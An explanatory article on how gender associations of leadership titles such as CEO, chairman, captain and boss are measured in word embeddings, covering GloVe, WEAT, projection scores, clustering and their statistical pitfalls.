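# Why CEO, chairman and captain sit near male names in word embeddings, and what this says about gender and authority

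## Word embeddings and the dispute over leadership words

A word embedding is a table that gives each word a list of numbers learned from text. In one widely used embedding, learned from web text, the words CEO, Captain and Chairman fall into the same group as men's first names such as Michael and Richard. Caliskan, Ajay and colleagues reported this grouping in *Gender Bias in Word Embeddings* (2022) and took it to suggest a link between men and corporate power.

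The program that produced the numbers had only text to work from, not records of who runs companies. A title can end up close to men's names because men hold most of the posts, because writers think of authority as male, or because English puts titles in front of names. Telling these explanations apart requires some knowledge of how the numbers were produced.

### How a word gets its numbers

Word embeddings are based on an observation linguists made in the 1950s, that words with similar meanings tend to appear in similar contexts. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) illustrates this with the word "ongchoi". A reader who has never seen the word, but reads that ongchoi is sautéed with garlic and served over rice, will guess that it is a leafy green, because words like "spinach" and "chard" appear in the same contexts.

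A program can make much the same inference by counting. For every occurrence of a word in a large body of text, it counts the words within, say, four places on either side. The table below shows invented counts for three words, with their neighbours along the top.

| | board | company | said | sugar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEO | 6 | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| chairman | 9 | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| teaspoon | 0 | 0 | 1 | 12 |

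Each row is a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The rows for CEO and chairman are similar because the two words have neighbours in common, even though the table records no case of one appearing next to the other.

Cosine similarity puts a figure on this likeness. If one draws two vectors as arrows from the same point, it is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

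The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two rows, and the bottom is the product of the arrows' lengths. For CEO and chairman the top is 6×9 + 9×6 + 8×8 + 0×0 = 172, and each arrow has length √181, so the cosine is 172/181, or about 0.95. CEO and teaspoon share only the neighbour "said", and their cosine is about 0.05. A cosine of 1 means the arrows point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. Trained embeddings also contain negative numbers, so their cosines can be negative.

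Dividing by the vectors' lengths keeps a word from looking different merely because it is common. In the Wikipedia counts that Jurafsky and Martin print, "information" occurs roughly twice as often as "digital" near the words "computer" and "data". The cosine between "information" and "digital", calculated from only the counts for "computer", "data" and "pie", is still 0.996, compared with 0.02 between "information" and "cherry".

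A leadership title has a male association when its average cosine similarity to a list of words for men (he, man, brother) is higher than its average cosine similarity to a matching list of words for women.

### word2vec, GloVe and fastText

A real table of counts has a column for every word in the vocabulary, and most of its entries are zero. Modern embeddings compress this information into a few hundred numbers per word, and the best-known methods do so in different ways. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) introduced word2vec, in which a program adjusts the vectors until they are good at predicting a word from its neighbours, or the neighbours from the word. *GloVe* (Pennington, Socher and Manning, 2014) presented the method of the same name, which fits vectors to the finished table of counts for the whole body of text.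 *Enriching Word Vectors with Subword Information* (Bojanowski, Grave and colleagues, 2016) described fastText, which trains much as word2vec does but builds each word's vector by adding up vectors for the pieces of three to six letters inside it.

The grouping of CEO with Michael comes from GloVe. Write X_ij for the number of times word j occurs near word i. Each word gets one vector w for its role as the word in the middle, another vector w̃ for its role as a neighbour, and a constant b for each role. The program looks for values that make

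w_i · w̃_j + b_i + b̃_j ≈ log X_ij

as nearly true as possible over all pairs of words that occur together, with less weight on rare pairs. The logarithm matters because the difference of two logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio, so differences between vectors come to represent ratios of counts. Pennington and colleagues give the example of ice and steam in a text of six billion tokens (words and punctuation marks). "Solid" was 8.9 times as likely to appear near ice as near steam, "gas" only 0.085 times as likely, while "water" and "fashion", which do not tell the two apart, had ratios of 1.36 and 0.96. Put "he" and "she" in place of ice and steam, and the same arithmetic separates the neighbours that go with men from those that go with women. Gender therefore shows up in an embedding that nobody designed to contain it.

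fastText's letter pieces raise a question about "chairman", which has "man" in its spelling. If one counts the end of a word as a character, as fastText does, chairman and man have three pieces in common. But chairman has exactly the same three in common with woman. They make up half of the pieces of "man" and only a fifth of those of "woman", so the spelling may still tilt the vector towards men, though less than one might expect. CEO and captain have no such pieces. A variant in *Advances in Pre-Training Distributed Word Representations* (2017) dilutes the effect of spelling further, since it gives the whole word a vector of its own and adds only the average of the pieces.

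All of these are static embeddings, which give a word the same vector in every sentence, so the captain of a ship and the captain of a football team share one. The GloVe vectors behind the 2022 finding, trained on 840 billion tokens, keep capitals, so Captain and captain have separate vectors with separate neighbours. The newer GloVe vectors in *A New Pair of GloVes* (Carlson, Bauer and Manning, 2025) are all lower-case, so CEO and ceo are merged. Carlson and colleagues still see a use for static embeddings where data or computing power is limited, and in research that needs a model people can inspect, although larger language models have overtaken them for many purposes.

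### Stereotypes and the picture of a leader

*Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) uses "stereotype" to mean a bias that many people in a group hold. The stereotype that matters most for leadership concerns agency, the psychologists' word for traits such as assertiveness, independence and decisiveness. People tend to credit men with more agency and to expect it of leaders, which leads to the claim that people picture a leader as a man. Children form a similar picture of scientists early. *Social biases in word embeddings and their relation to human cognition* (Caliskan and Lewis) cites research in which about 60% of kindergarten children asked to draw a scientist drew a man, as did about 80% of students by high school. Such a picture can get into text without anyone stating it, because a writer who imagines a chief executive as a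 man will write "he".

### Three accounts of the male association

The composition account attributes the male association to the share of men who hold these positions. If nine in ten chief executives are men, most reports about a chief executive will have "he", "his" or a man's name near the title, which will place the title's vector closer to male words. On this view, a title that women and men hold equally should have no gender association, a title that mostly women hold should have a female one, and the male association of CEO should weaken as more women become chief executives. Authority itself should make no difference, so a management job and a clerical job with the same share of women should have the same association.

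Text overrepresents the heads of large firms and office-holders of the past, so a post that is evenly split between women and men today may still lean male because much of the text describes years when it was not. Garg and colleagues found, in results that Caliskan and Lewis reproduce, that occupations with roughly equal numbers of women and men had very little lean in an embedding of Google News text. But in embeddings of historical American text, one for each decade from 1910 to 1990, even the evenly split occupations sat closer to words for men. The composition account predicts the news result but does not fully explain the historical one.

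The stereotype account accepts that the share of men in a job matters, but adds that beliefs about who is fit for authority also affect how people write about it. If so, the male association should remain after controlling for the share of men, and it should be stronger for titles that suggest command than for other jobs with the same share. People's ratings of how masculine a job seems should also help predict its association, beyond what workforce figures predict. This is hard to test because jobs held mostly by men are usually also seen as masculine, so the informative titles are those where the share of men and the masculinity ratings differ.

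The text-pattern account instead attributes the male lean to writing habits and to the way the lean is measured. English writers often put a title directly before a name, as in Captain Smith or CEO Richard Jones. A title that often appears where "Mr." could appear will come to share neighbours with names, whatever people believe about authority. If this is the main cause, "Captain" should lie closer to names than "captain" does, and titles that rarely come before a name should lie further away. The result should also change with the choice of text and reference words. Words unrelated to authority should lean male too, and many do. Caliskan and colleagues found that 774 of the 1,000 most frequent words in GloVe lie closer to the words for men than to the words for women. The male lean of a common word like "chairman" therefore has to be compared with the lean of other common words before it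 can be called remarkable.

Writing habits can also have the opposite effect, because people mention gender when it is unexpected. Bolukbasi and colleagues point out that "male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse", so a simple count of adjacent words would make nurse a male word. Similarly, a phrase like "female CEO" puts a word for women next to the title. In the embedding they studied, nurse is still closer to female than to male, because its vector depends on all the words that appear around it, and the adjective in front is only a small part of that context.

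The three accounts are compatible, and in places they depend on each other. The habit of writing CEO before a name can explain why the title ends up near names, but not why those names are Michael and Richard rather than Susan and Karen. For that, men must also hold more of the posts or get more of the coverage. Beliefs about fitness to lead affect who gets appointed, so some of the difference in headcount may result from stereotypes. Text may also influence beliefs. Caliskan and Lewis think it almost certain that people's biases shape the statistics of language, but they leave open whether people also pick up stereotypes from those statistics. Evidence is more likely to show how much each account contributes than to show that only one is true. The useful comparisons hold headcount fixed while beliefs vary, or hold both fixed while the way of writing changes.

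### What "bias" means here

Some of the disagreement is about the word "bias", which in its statistical sense means a lean and does not imply error or harm. Bolukbasi and colleagues note that the closeness of "nurse" to "woman" is not suspicious in itself, because "nurse" is also fairly close to "man" and all three words refer to humans. Unequal distances suggest bias, but only for words that are not gendered by definition. "Brother" is therefore expected to be closer to "man", while "CEO" and "captain" have no gender by definition. "Chairman" is harder to classify because it ends in "man" but women have held the title.

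Bias can also mean a false belief, such as the belief that women cannot run companies. Someone who believes this and someone who correctly believes that most chief executives are men may both write sentences that put "he" near "CEO". An embedding trained on either person's sentences will show the same association between the two words, so a reader cannot tell from the embedding alone which belief the writer held.

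Bias can also mean an unfair effect, which arises only when someone uses the embedding. Bolukbasi and colleagues imagine a search for a computer science doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, where the directory has 127 nearly identical pages that differ only in the students' names. If the embedding places computing terms closer to John than to Mary, the search engine will rank John's page above Mary's. This can happen without anyone holding a false belief. Even an embedding that perfectly reflected the numbers of men and women among chief executives could still lower Mary's page in a search for a chief executive, however well qualified she was.

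## How the male association of a word is measured

The simplest measure of a title's male association is its average similarity to the male words minus its average similarity to the female words. Researchers seldom report this difference directly, but use closely related scores. These scores have different scales, and some can rank two titles in the opposite order from the simple difference. In the formulas below, a positive number means a male association, so the signs are reversed from those in some of the original papers.

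### Projection on the gender direction

Subtracting the vector for "she" from the vector for "he" gives an arrow that runs from one word to the other. Bolukbasi and colleagues scaled every vector to length one and measured how far each occupation word reaches along this arrow:

projection(w) = w · g, where g = (he − she) / ‖he − she‖

A word's male association can be measured by projecting its vector, w, onto a gender direction, g, which is the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she". Both w and g are scaled to length one, so the projection equals the cosine of the angle between them. "Man Is to Computer Programmer as Woman Is to Homemaker?" uses "he" and "she" because both words are common and have few other senses. "Man", by contrast, can also mean humankind or be a verb, as in "man the station".

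A single pair is still fragile, so they also built a direction from ten pairs, among them woman–man, daughter–son and Mary–John. One might expect the ten differences to be parallel, but they are not. Each pair has associations of its own, some words have stray meanings (one can grandfather a regulation but not grandmother it), and counts from any finite text are noisy. Principal component analysis, a method for finding the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, produced one direction that accounted for far more of the variation than any other. A whole list N of supposedly neutral words then gets the score

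DirectBias = (1/|N|) Σ |cos(w, g)|

which came to 0.08 for 327 occupations. (The full formula has an exponent that makes the score more or less strict.) Because it uses absolute values, male and female leans add up instead of cancelling, so the score shows how gendered the list is but not which way it leans.

The direction along which vectors vary most need not be the one along which the pairs differ consistently. Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings*, proved this with a two-dimensional example. Suppose that in two pairs the man's word lies one unit to the left and the woman's one unit to the right. In the first pair the man's word is also two units up and the woman's two units down, and in the second pair these vertical positions are swapped. The man's word is always to the left of the woman's, but the vertical differences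 are larger, so the analysis yields the vertical direction. A word pointing straight up then gets the highest possible score, although on average it is equally similar to the men's words and the women's.

The ten English pairs seem more reliable. Bolukbasi and colleagues asked crowd workers for words that are male or female by definition, and tested how accurately each pair sorted the 100 most popular suggestions. Accuracy ranged from 75% for Mary–John to 93% for the best pair. The word "male" falls on the female side of the direction, though not as far as "female" does, perhaps because of phrases like "male nurse". *Is She Even Relevant?* (2026) repeats a broader criticism from work published in 2020, that information about gender is spread over hundreds of directions, so any single one misses part of it.

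### WEAT and SC-WEAT

The Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT, copies a test from psychology. In the Implicit Association Test people sort words as fast as they can, and psychologists take quicker responses to a pairing as a sign that the two ideas are linked in the person's mind. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, put cosine similarity in the place of reaction time. For a single word w, with A the list of male words and B the list of female words, the gap is

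s(w) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B

WEAT compares two equal-sized sets of words, X and Y, which could be leadership titles and clerical titles:

d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / standard deviation of s over X and Y together

To calculate a p-value, researchers pool the words of X and Y, split them into two equal sets in every possible way, and add up the association scores s in each set. The p-value is the share of splits in which the first total exceeds the second by more than it does for the original sets. With eight words in each set, there are 12,870 possible splits. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan found an effect size of d = 1.81 in GloVe when they used men's and women's names as X and Y, and career and family words as A and B. The human version of the test had given 0.72, but they warn against comparing the two figures because the "subjects" in their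 experiment are words, not people.

WEAT alone cannot show that leadership titles lean male, because d would still be large and positive if they leaned slightly female and clerical titles leaned strongly female. It can also miss existing associations. Schröder and colleagues point out that d is zero when X and Y each contain one male-leaning word and one female-leaning word in matching strengths.

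A claim about one title calls for the single-category version, SC-WEAT, which the 2017 paper introduced under the name WEFAT:

d(w) = (mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B) / standard deviation of cos(w, x) over all words x in A and B

In their 2022 study of GloVe and fastText, Caliskan and colleagues compared how strongly a word was associated with a male list, "male, he, him, his, man, boy, son, brother", and a female list, "female, she, her, hers, woman, girl, daughter, sister". The method requires at least eight words in each list.

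Suppose a title has cosines of 0.30, 0.26, 0.28 and 0.24 with four male words, and 0.22, 0.18, 0.20 and 0.16 with four female words. The averages are 0.27 and 0.19, so the gap is 0.08. The eight numbers have an overall mean of 0.23, and their squared distances from it add up to 0.0168. Dividing by seven and taking the square root gives a sample standard deviation of about 0.049. The gap divided by this standard deviation is about 1.63. The title is closer to every male word than to any female word, a result that occurs in only one of the 70 ways to split the eight numbers into a male group and a female group of four. With eight words in each group, it would occur in only one of 12,870 ways, which is one reason to insist on longer lists.

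The value of d reflects how consistently the male and female reference words differ in their similarity to a title, so a tiny gap can produce a higher d than a big one. A d of 1.63 therefore doesn't necessarily mean a big gap, even though Cohen's rule of thumb, which the 2022 study follows, labels anything from 0.8 upwards "large". The table compares the title above with two more invented titles.

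| | Cosines with male words | Cosines with female words | Gap | d, sample s.d. | d, population s.d. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title 1 | 0.30, 0.26, 0.28, 0.24 | 0.22, 0.18, 0.20, 0.16 | 0.08 | 1.63 | 1.75 |
| Title 2 | 0.60, 0.20, 0.45, 0.15 | 0.40, 0.06, 0.24, 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Title 3 | 0.201 four times | 0.200 four times | 0.001 | 1.87 | 2.00 |

Title 2 has twice the gap of Title 1 but half the d, and Title 3 has almost no gap but the highest d. This can happen because d divides the gap by the standard deviation of all the cosines. When the words within each list agree perfectly, every cosine lies half the gap away from the overall mean. The population standard deviation, which divides by the number of values rather than one less, is then half the gap, so d is 2 however small the gap is. Schröder and colleagues proved that WEAT's d always lies between −2 and 2, and the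 same algebra covers SC-WEAT. Cohen's labels don't suit this d well because they were meant for a statistic that divides by the spread within each group and has no such limit.

The raw gap has a different weakness. Schröder and colleagues show that it can be rewritten as

s(w) = cos(w, â − b̂) × ‖â − b̂‖

where â and b̂ are the averages of the male and female reference vectors, each first scaled to length one. The gap is therefore a projection on a gender direction, one made from the averages of the two lists, multiplied by the distance between those averages. If the averages are only 0.1 apart in some embedding, no word in it can have a gap above 0.1. A gap of 0.08 would be close to the maximum there and unremarkable in an embedding where the lists lie far apart. A careful report of a title's score gives both numbers, the gap for its size and d for its consistency.

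### Relative norm difference

Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017), in *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*, wanted a simple score that they could set beside a century of census figures. They averaged the vectors for about twenty male words into one vector, v_m, did the same for female words to get v_f, and compared straight-line distances:

relative norm difference = Σ (‖w − v_f‖ − ‖w − v_m‖), summed over the words w in a list

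A word closer to the male average than to the female average contributes a positive amount. Using cosine similarity instead of distance barely changes the ranking of words. Garg and colleagues found a correlation of 0.998 between the two versions across occupations in the Google News embedding.

The two versions of the score correlate because distance falls as similarity rises. For a word vector w of length one and a list's average vector v, ‖w − v‖² = 1 + ‖v‖² − 2 w · v. But the average of several unit vectors is shorter than one unit, and it gets shorter the more the words in the list scatter. Unless the averages are rescaled, a difference in scatter between the two lists shifts all the scores in roughly the same direction, which the correlation does not reflect. The two versions can therefore rank jobs almost identically by how male they lean, yet differ on which job is neutral.

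### Grouping words by k-means

The scores so far place a word on a line between male and female, but the grouping of CEO with Michael and Richard came from k-means, which sorts vectors into a chosen number of groups, k. The program starts with k points scattered among the vectors and assigns each word's vector to the nearest point. It then moves each point to the average of the vectors assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. To choose k, researchers can run the program with many values and look for the "elbow", the value after which extra groups hardly bring the words closer to the centres of their groups.

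Caliskan and colleagues used SC-WEAT to select the 1,000 most frequent GloVe words with a male association of at least d = 0.5 and a p-value below 0.05. They then grouped those words using k-means with k = 11 and labelled the groups by hand. K-means uses all 300 numbers in each word's vector, so it can separate words by topic, which a single association score cannot do. "Michael", "Google" and "soldier" all passed the threshold for male association, but k-means put them in separate groups for names, technology companies and war.

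The order of the steps limits what one can conclude from the result. The group is male because the SC-WEAT filter admitted only male-leaning words to this batch. CEO could not have been grouped with women's names such as Alice and Julia, which were in the other batch. The k-means clustering shows that CEO resembles names more than it resembles words for engineering or sport. Nearly every group consists almost wholly of capitalised words or almost wholly of lower-case ones, which Caliskan and colleagues attribute to the capitals in web headlines. A capitalised title therefore had fewer groups it was likely to join. The algorithm also assigns every word to a group, even when the fit is poor.

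In *Sexism in the Judiciary*, Baker Gillis (2021) reversed the order, using an embedding trained on 6.7 million documents of American case law. Baker Gillis first grouped the whole vocabulary with k-means, then kept the 500 words whose use differed most between sentences about men and sentences about women. A title such as CEO can therefore be grouped with names of either gender.

### The choice of reference words

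All of these scores depend on which words stand for men and women, especially when the lists are short. Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020), in *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, scored 320 professions with four measures, using ten reference pairs one at a time. Whether each of "professor", "professors", "Professor" and "PROFESSOR" leaned male or female depended on the pair. They measured how well the pairs agreed on the direction of the lean with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It was between 0.42 and 0.45 for three of the measures and 0.29 for the fourth.

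Longer lists have problems too. Garg and colleagues' lists contain many words for relatives (uncles, nieces, brothers, mothers), and Baker Gillis objects that such words pull towards family topics and away from work for reasons other than gender. This effect cancels out only if the text ties male relatives to family topics as strongly as it does female relatives. The women's list also contains "femen", which appears to be a mistake for "females"; Baker Gillis's reprint keeps it. On the case-law embedding, these gender words combined with the employment words of Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan gave a lean of 0.03 towards men. Using only part of the employment list gave a lean of 0.013 towards women. Lists that Baker Gillis drew from the case law itself gave a lean of 0.19 towards men.

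When first names are used to measure a title's male association, the score partly reflects the habit of writing titles before names. Pronouns avoid this problem because they do not follow titles in this way, and they also refer to people named sentences earlier. The evidence that a title leans male is much stronger when it does so in separate tests against pronouns, nouns and names than when only one kind of word is tested.

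The score depends on which words are chosen, and researchers usually respond by measuring how much. *Gendered Cultural Discourse in Japan across the Prewar-Postwar Transition* (2025) does this by drawing new lists at random from its gender words and topic words, allowing repeats, and recalculating the score each time, which gives a range of scores instead of one. This guards against a result that depends on one or two odd words, but it doesn't help if the whole list is skewed, because every redrawn list has the same fault. Someone has to look at the words to find that fault, as van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Badder Seeds*, stress when they re-examine an earlier argument that reference words can carry biases themselves.

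Bolukbasi and colleagues projected the same occupations on the she–he direction in a word2vec embedding of news and a GloVe embedding of web pages, and the two rankings correlated at 0.81. The gender association of occupations as a group is therefore fairly stable across texts, although the score of any one word can vary.

### Common words tend to score male

The second objection, that the measure depends on word frequency, is harder to answer by adding words to a list. In *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023) sorted the vocabulary by frequency and found that, in GloVe, roughly the 3,000 most frequent words tend to lean male and rarer words tend to lean female. In word2vec, the male lean was concentrated in the top 100 words. This pattern could have reflected English usage, since common words might really appear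 more often near words for men.

To test whether a word's frequency affects its measured gender association, researchers shuffled the words of the April 2021 English Wikipedia, about 1.7 billion tokens, five times. Shuffling preserves each word's frequency but destroys its context, so no word in the shuffled text has a real association with men or women. Embeddings trained on this text still showed a male association that grew with word frequency, and the effect was large for words occurring more than about 10,000 times.

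Their explanation is that embeddings store frequency along with meaning, and the male reference words are more frequent. In their Wikipedia text, "he" occurs 11.8 million times and "she" 3.5 million. Common words tend to have similar vectors, so a common word ends up nearer to "he". Frequency may therefore account for some of the male lean of a title like "chairman". One way to check is to compare the title with "boy" and "girl", which are about equally common (124,000 and 142,000 occurrences). If it still leaned male, that would be harder to explain by frequency.

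Valentini and colleagues propose a replacement that skips the vectors and uses counts directly:

bias(w) = log [ P(w | near a male word) / P(w | near a female word) ]

This score showed no clear dependence on frequency, but it skewed slightly male throughout. It reflects only which words appear near each other and ignores shared neighbours, so phrases like "male nurse" can distort it.

Embedding scores can still be useful for comparing words of similar frequency, since frequency cannot explain a difference between two equally common words. *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether abstract words lean more male than concrete ones in 12 language models, controlling for frequency, length, number of senses and part of speech. Words one standard deviation more concrete scored 0.10 standard deviations lower in masculine association, and more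 concrete words leaned less male in 11 of the 12 models. The relation also held among the least frequent fifth of the words. A study of leadership titles could use the same controls.

Baker Gillis uses a simpler test: how unusual a score is compared with those of other words. Among the 20,000 most frequent words in the case-law embedding, the average lean was close to zero and the standard deviation was 0.07. The lean of 0.03 from the borrowed lists is therefore ordinary, while the 0.19 from the new lists is unusually large.

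### Analogy puzzles

Much of the public idea of biased embeddings comes from analogies such as "man is to doctor as woman is to nurse". To complete one, a program takes the vector for "doctor", subtracts "man", adds "woman", and finds the nearest word. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, pointed out that the standard code bars the program from returning any word in the question, so it cannot return "doctor". When they removed this restriction, the program returned "doctor" for "woman", and it completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "computer programmer".

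The program is barred from returning any of the words in the question because most analogies in the standard test set have four different words. Without this rule, accuracy on that set fell from 74% to 21%, often because the program returned "king" where "queen" was wanted. So if the program completes "man is to doctor as woman is to" with "doctor" when the rule is off, or with "nurse" when it is on, the answer is only weak evidence about whether the embedding is biased. The same would hold for an analogy about a boss or a captain.

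Bolukbasi and colleagues used a different formula, which takes only "she" and "he" as input and searches for pairs of words whose difference is parallel to theirs. This gives researchers less room to search for a result they want, but in practice it excludes pairs in which both words are the same, and its results depend on settings. Nissim and colleagues tested the analogy "man is to doctor as woman is to X" while varying the size of the vocabulary and the distance allowed between the two words. Depending on these settings, the answer was "doctors", "nurse", "midwife", "gynecologist" or "woman". "Gynecologist" ranks 51,839th in frequency, so it fell just outside the original limit of 50,000 words. It is also ambiguous, since it may reflect the gender of the patients rather than that of the doctors.

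Nissim and colleagues accept that embeddings contain human biases, but they argue against using analogies to find them. The best-known examples from Bolukbasi and colleagues' search are also more stereotyped than its output as a whole. Of the 150 pairs it generated, 29 were rated as stereotypes by at least half of the crowd workers. The four measures above do not depend on the bar, because they compare similarities for a word the researcher has already chosen.

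### How far to trust a significant result

A small p-value in WEAT reflects the choice of words, and researchers have found several ways in which it can mislead. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak (2023), in *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation*, object that the test averages many cosines and then treats each average as a single observation. They generated data from a model with no bias built in and easily obtained results like the published ones. Their alternative keeps the individual cosines and estimates the uncertainty at each level. *Statistical Uncertainty in Word Embeddings* (2024) addresses a separate problem, which is that reshuffling the words does not account for how little text a rare word's vector may be based on. Its method, GloVe-V, adds a margin of error to the vectors. This matters when comparing a common title with a rare one, such as "chairman" with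 "chairwoman".

The latest challenge concerns the geometry. Cosines are easiest to interpret when vectors spread evenly in all directions, and in practice they bunch together. Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, found an average cosine of 0.19 between random vectors in a GloVe embedding and 0.06 in word2vec. In GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, it was 0.997, so almost all vectors pointed the same way. If the bunching added the same amount to every cosine, it would cancel out of the gap, but it need not affect both lists equally. Their correction subtracts the average vector μ and rescales the rest until the spread is equal in every direction:

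z = Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ)

Here Σ is the table of variances and covariances of the vectors. Researchers ran the ten standard WEAT tests on seven models before and after this step. Of the 70 results, 12 lost statistical significance and 10 gained it. GPT-2's link between mathematics and male words changed sign, from −0.58 to 0.69.

The correction weakened the static embeddings' results less on the test closest to leadership, which links men's names with career words. The effect size d fell from 1.72 to 1.63 in GloVe and from 1.89 to 1.81 in word2vec. But word2vec's results for mathematics against the arts, and for science against the arts, were no longer significant. It is unclear whether word2vec's corrected figures are the right ones, because the correction brought its similarities slightly closer to human judgements on only one of the three benchmarks that Ono and colleagues tried, and moved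 them slightly further away on the other two. GloVe's similarities moved closer to human judgements on all three.

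## What the measurements show for CEO, chairman, captain and boss

Three studies supply most of the evidence on these words, and none scored all four. Bolukbasi and colleagues found captain and boss near the male end of a list of occupations in news text, but their method left out CEO and chairman. Caliskan and colleagues found CEO, chairman and captain among men's names in web text, but reported no scores for them. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan tested career words, of which only "executive" can be a title. Together the studies are good evidence that these words lean male, but much weaker evidence that the lean has to do with power.

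### Captain and boss in news text

Bolukbasi and colleagues projected occupation words from the Google News embedding onto the she–he direction and listed the twelve most extreme words at each end. The male words, starting with the most male, are maestro, skipper, protege, philosopher, captain, architect, financier, warrior, broadcaster, magician, fighter pilot and boss. The female words are homemaker, nurse, receptionist, librarian, socialite, hairdresser, nanny, bookkeeper, stylist, housekeeper, interior designer and guidance counselor. Skipper, captain and boss are positions of command, while none of the female words are. The twelve male words are roughly the most male 4% of the study's 327 occupations.

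In news text, "skipper" often means the captain of a cricket side or the manager of a baseball team, and in British football reports "the boss" is the manager. A static embedding blends these uses with the ordinary ones, so part of the lean toward male names may come from sports coverage rather than from text about offices or ships.

CEO could not have made the list because Bolukbasi and colleagues discarded every entry that contained a capital letter, a digit or a punctuation mark. This reduced the 50,000 most frequent entries in the embedding to 26,377 words and short phrases. Chairman passed this filter, but they treated it as male by definition. To find words that are gendered by definition, they collected entries whose definition in WordNet, an electronic dictionary, mentions a man, a woman or a relative of one sex. They then picked out the clear cases by hand and counted a word as neutral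 when in doubt. The 218 words they picked include chairman, brother, king, spokesman and congressman, but not captain, skipper or boss. The printed twelve also leave out occupations whose spelling suggests a gender, such as businesswoman.

Chairman's absence from the twelve therefore doesn't show that it leans less male than captain. The crowd workers who judged the study's analogies also treated chairman as male by definition. All ten accepted "she is to chairwoman as he is to chairman" as appropriate, and none called it a stereotype. If they are right, a male lean in chairman needs no more explanation than one in brother. But six years later, Caliskan and colleagues counted chairman as a sign of men's association with corporate power.

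The plural "captains" gives a different result in the same embedding. In *What are the biases in my word embedding?*, Swinger, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2018) used k-means to sort first names from US Social Security records into twelve groups and common lower-case words into 64 topics. Within each topic, they looked for the words most strongly associated with each group of names. The program had no information about gender, but the groups ranged from 98% to 4% female. "Captains", "setters" and "helpers" were associated with a group that includes Kayla and Kaylei, which is 78% female and has an average birth year of 1993. "Freshman", "eighth grade" and "bleachers" were associated with the same group, so these are probably captains of school volleyball teams. "Chairwoman", "registered nurse" and "homemaker" were associated with a group of older women's names, such as Janice and Jeanette.

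In the jobs topic, the most male group (Keith, Stan, Alfred) got "pitchman", "retired" and "pundit", but no leadership title. Swinger and colleagues kept only three words per group and topic, so the absence of leadership titles is weak evidence against a male association. The captains are more informative, because they suggest that a title's neighbours depend heavily on whom the text is about.

### Men's names and career words

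Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan tested names instead of titles. The men's names were John, Paul, Mike, Kevin, Steve, Greg, Jeff and Bill, and the women's names were Amy, Joan, Lisa, Sarah, Diana, Kate, Ann and Donna. The career words were executive, management, professional, corporation, salary, office, business and career. The family words were home, parents, children, family, cousins, marriage, wedding and relatives. The effect size on this test was 1.81 in GloVe, against 0.72 in people.

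The test compares paid work with home life, so it doesn't separate leadership from other jobs. Its career words include executive, management and corporation, but also salary and office, which apply to a receptionist too. A woman who cleans a bank departs from the pattern as much as one who runs it. As with any WEAT result, the gap may also come mostly from one side, in this case from women's names being closer to family words.

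The 2022 study, which used the same GloVe vectors, gives a hint of this. All sixteen names appear in its groups of men's and women's names. None of the eight career words appears in any of its male groups, although all eight are common on the web. Marriage and wedding both appear in female groups. This is only a hint because the 2022 study measured each word against pronouns and words like "brother", not names. The two studies also share the same vectors, so they are not independent evidence about web text.

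Chaloner and Maldonado (2019), in *Measuring Gender Bias in Word Embeddings across Domains*, repeated the career test on other kinds of text. They used eleven male words, such as he, man and father, and eleven female counterparts instead of first names, so the habit of writing titles before names can hardly explain their results. They also compared words for strength with words for weakness, which is closer to a test of authority because the strength list includes leader, command, power, dominant and assert. The table gives their effect sizes, with an asterisk where the p-value is below 0.05.

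| Text | Career against family | Strength against weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Google News | 1.37* | 0.89* |
| Twitter | 1.31* | 0.20 |
| Biomedical papers, 2-word window | −0.42 | 0.48 |
| Biomedical papers, 30-word window | 0.67 | 0.72* |
| GAP (Wikipedia passages) | 1.44* | 0.77* |

Career words lean male, relative to family words, in news, on Twitter and in GAP, but not reliably in biomedical papers. Strength words lean male, relative to weakness words, in news and GAP but not on Twitter. GAP's makers chose passages so that male and female pronouns would be equally frequent. This removes the surplus of "he" over "she", which Valentini and colleagues suspect pushes common words towards the male side. But GAP has a vocabulary of only 7,400 words and lacks 7 of the 15 strength words and 9 of the 15 weakness words, so its strength result of 0.77 rests on very little data. The career result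 is more reliable because only one word is missing from each list. Men and women evidently still appear in different contexts in GAP, despite the equal numbers of pronouns.

### Where the titles fell in the 2022 groups

Of the three main studies, only the 2022 one includes CEO. Its eleven male and eleven female groups contain only words whose association with the group's gender has an effect size (d) of at least 0.5 and a p-value below 0.05.

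The appendix lists the members of every group but not their scores, so we know only that CEO's score passed. The p-value was probably the harder condition to meet. If the p-value comes from reshuffling the sixteen reference words, a d of 0.5 is not significant, because a word needs a d of roughly 0.8 to get below 0.05.

A title's absence from the male groups is poor evidence that it has no male association, because six of the eight male reference words ("his", "him", "male", "boy", "son" and "brother") are also absent. Only "he" and "man" appear. This is probably because uneven similarities to the reference words lower d. "Brother", for example, is identical to one word on the male list and very similar to "sister" on the female list.

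The table shows where leadership titles ended up. A dash means that the spelling appears in none of the 22 groups, male or female.

| Title | With a capital | In lower case |
|---|---|---|
| CEO | Male Names | – |
| chairman | Male Names | Male Names |
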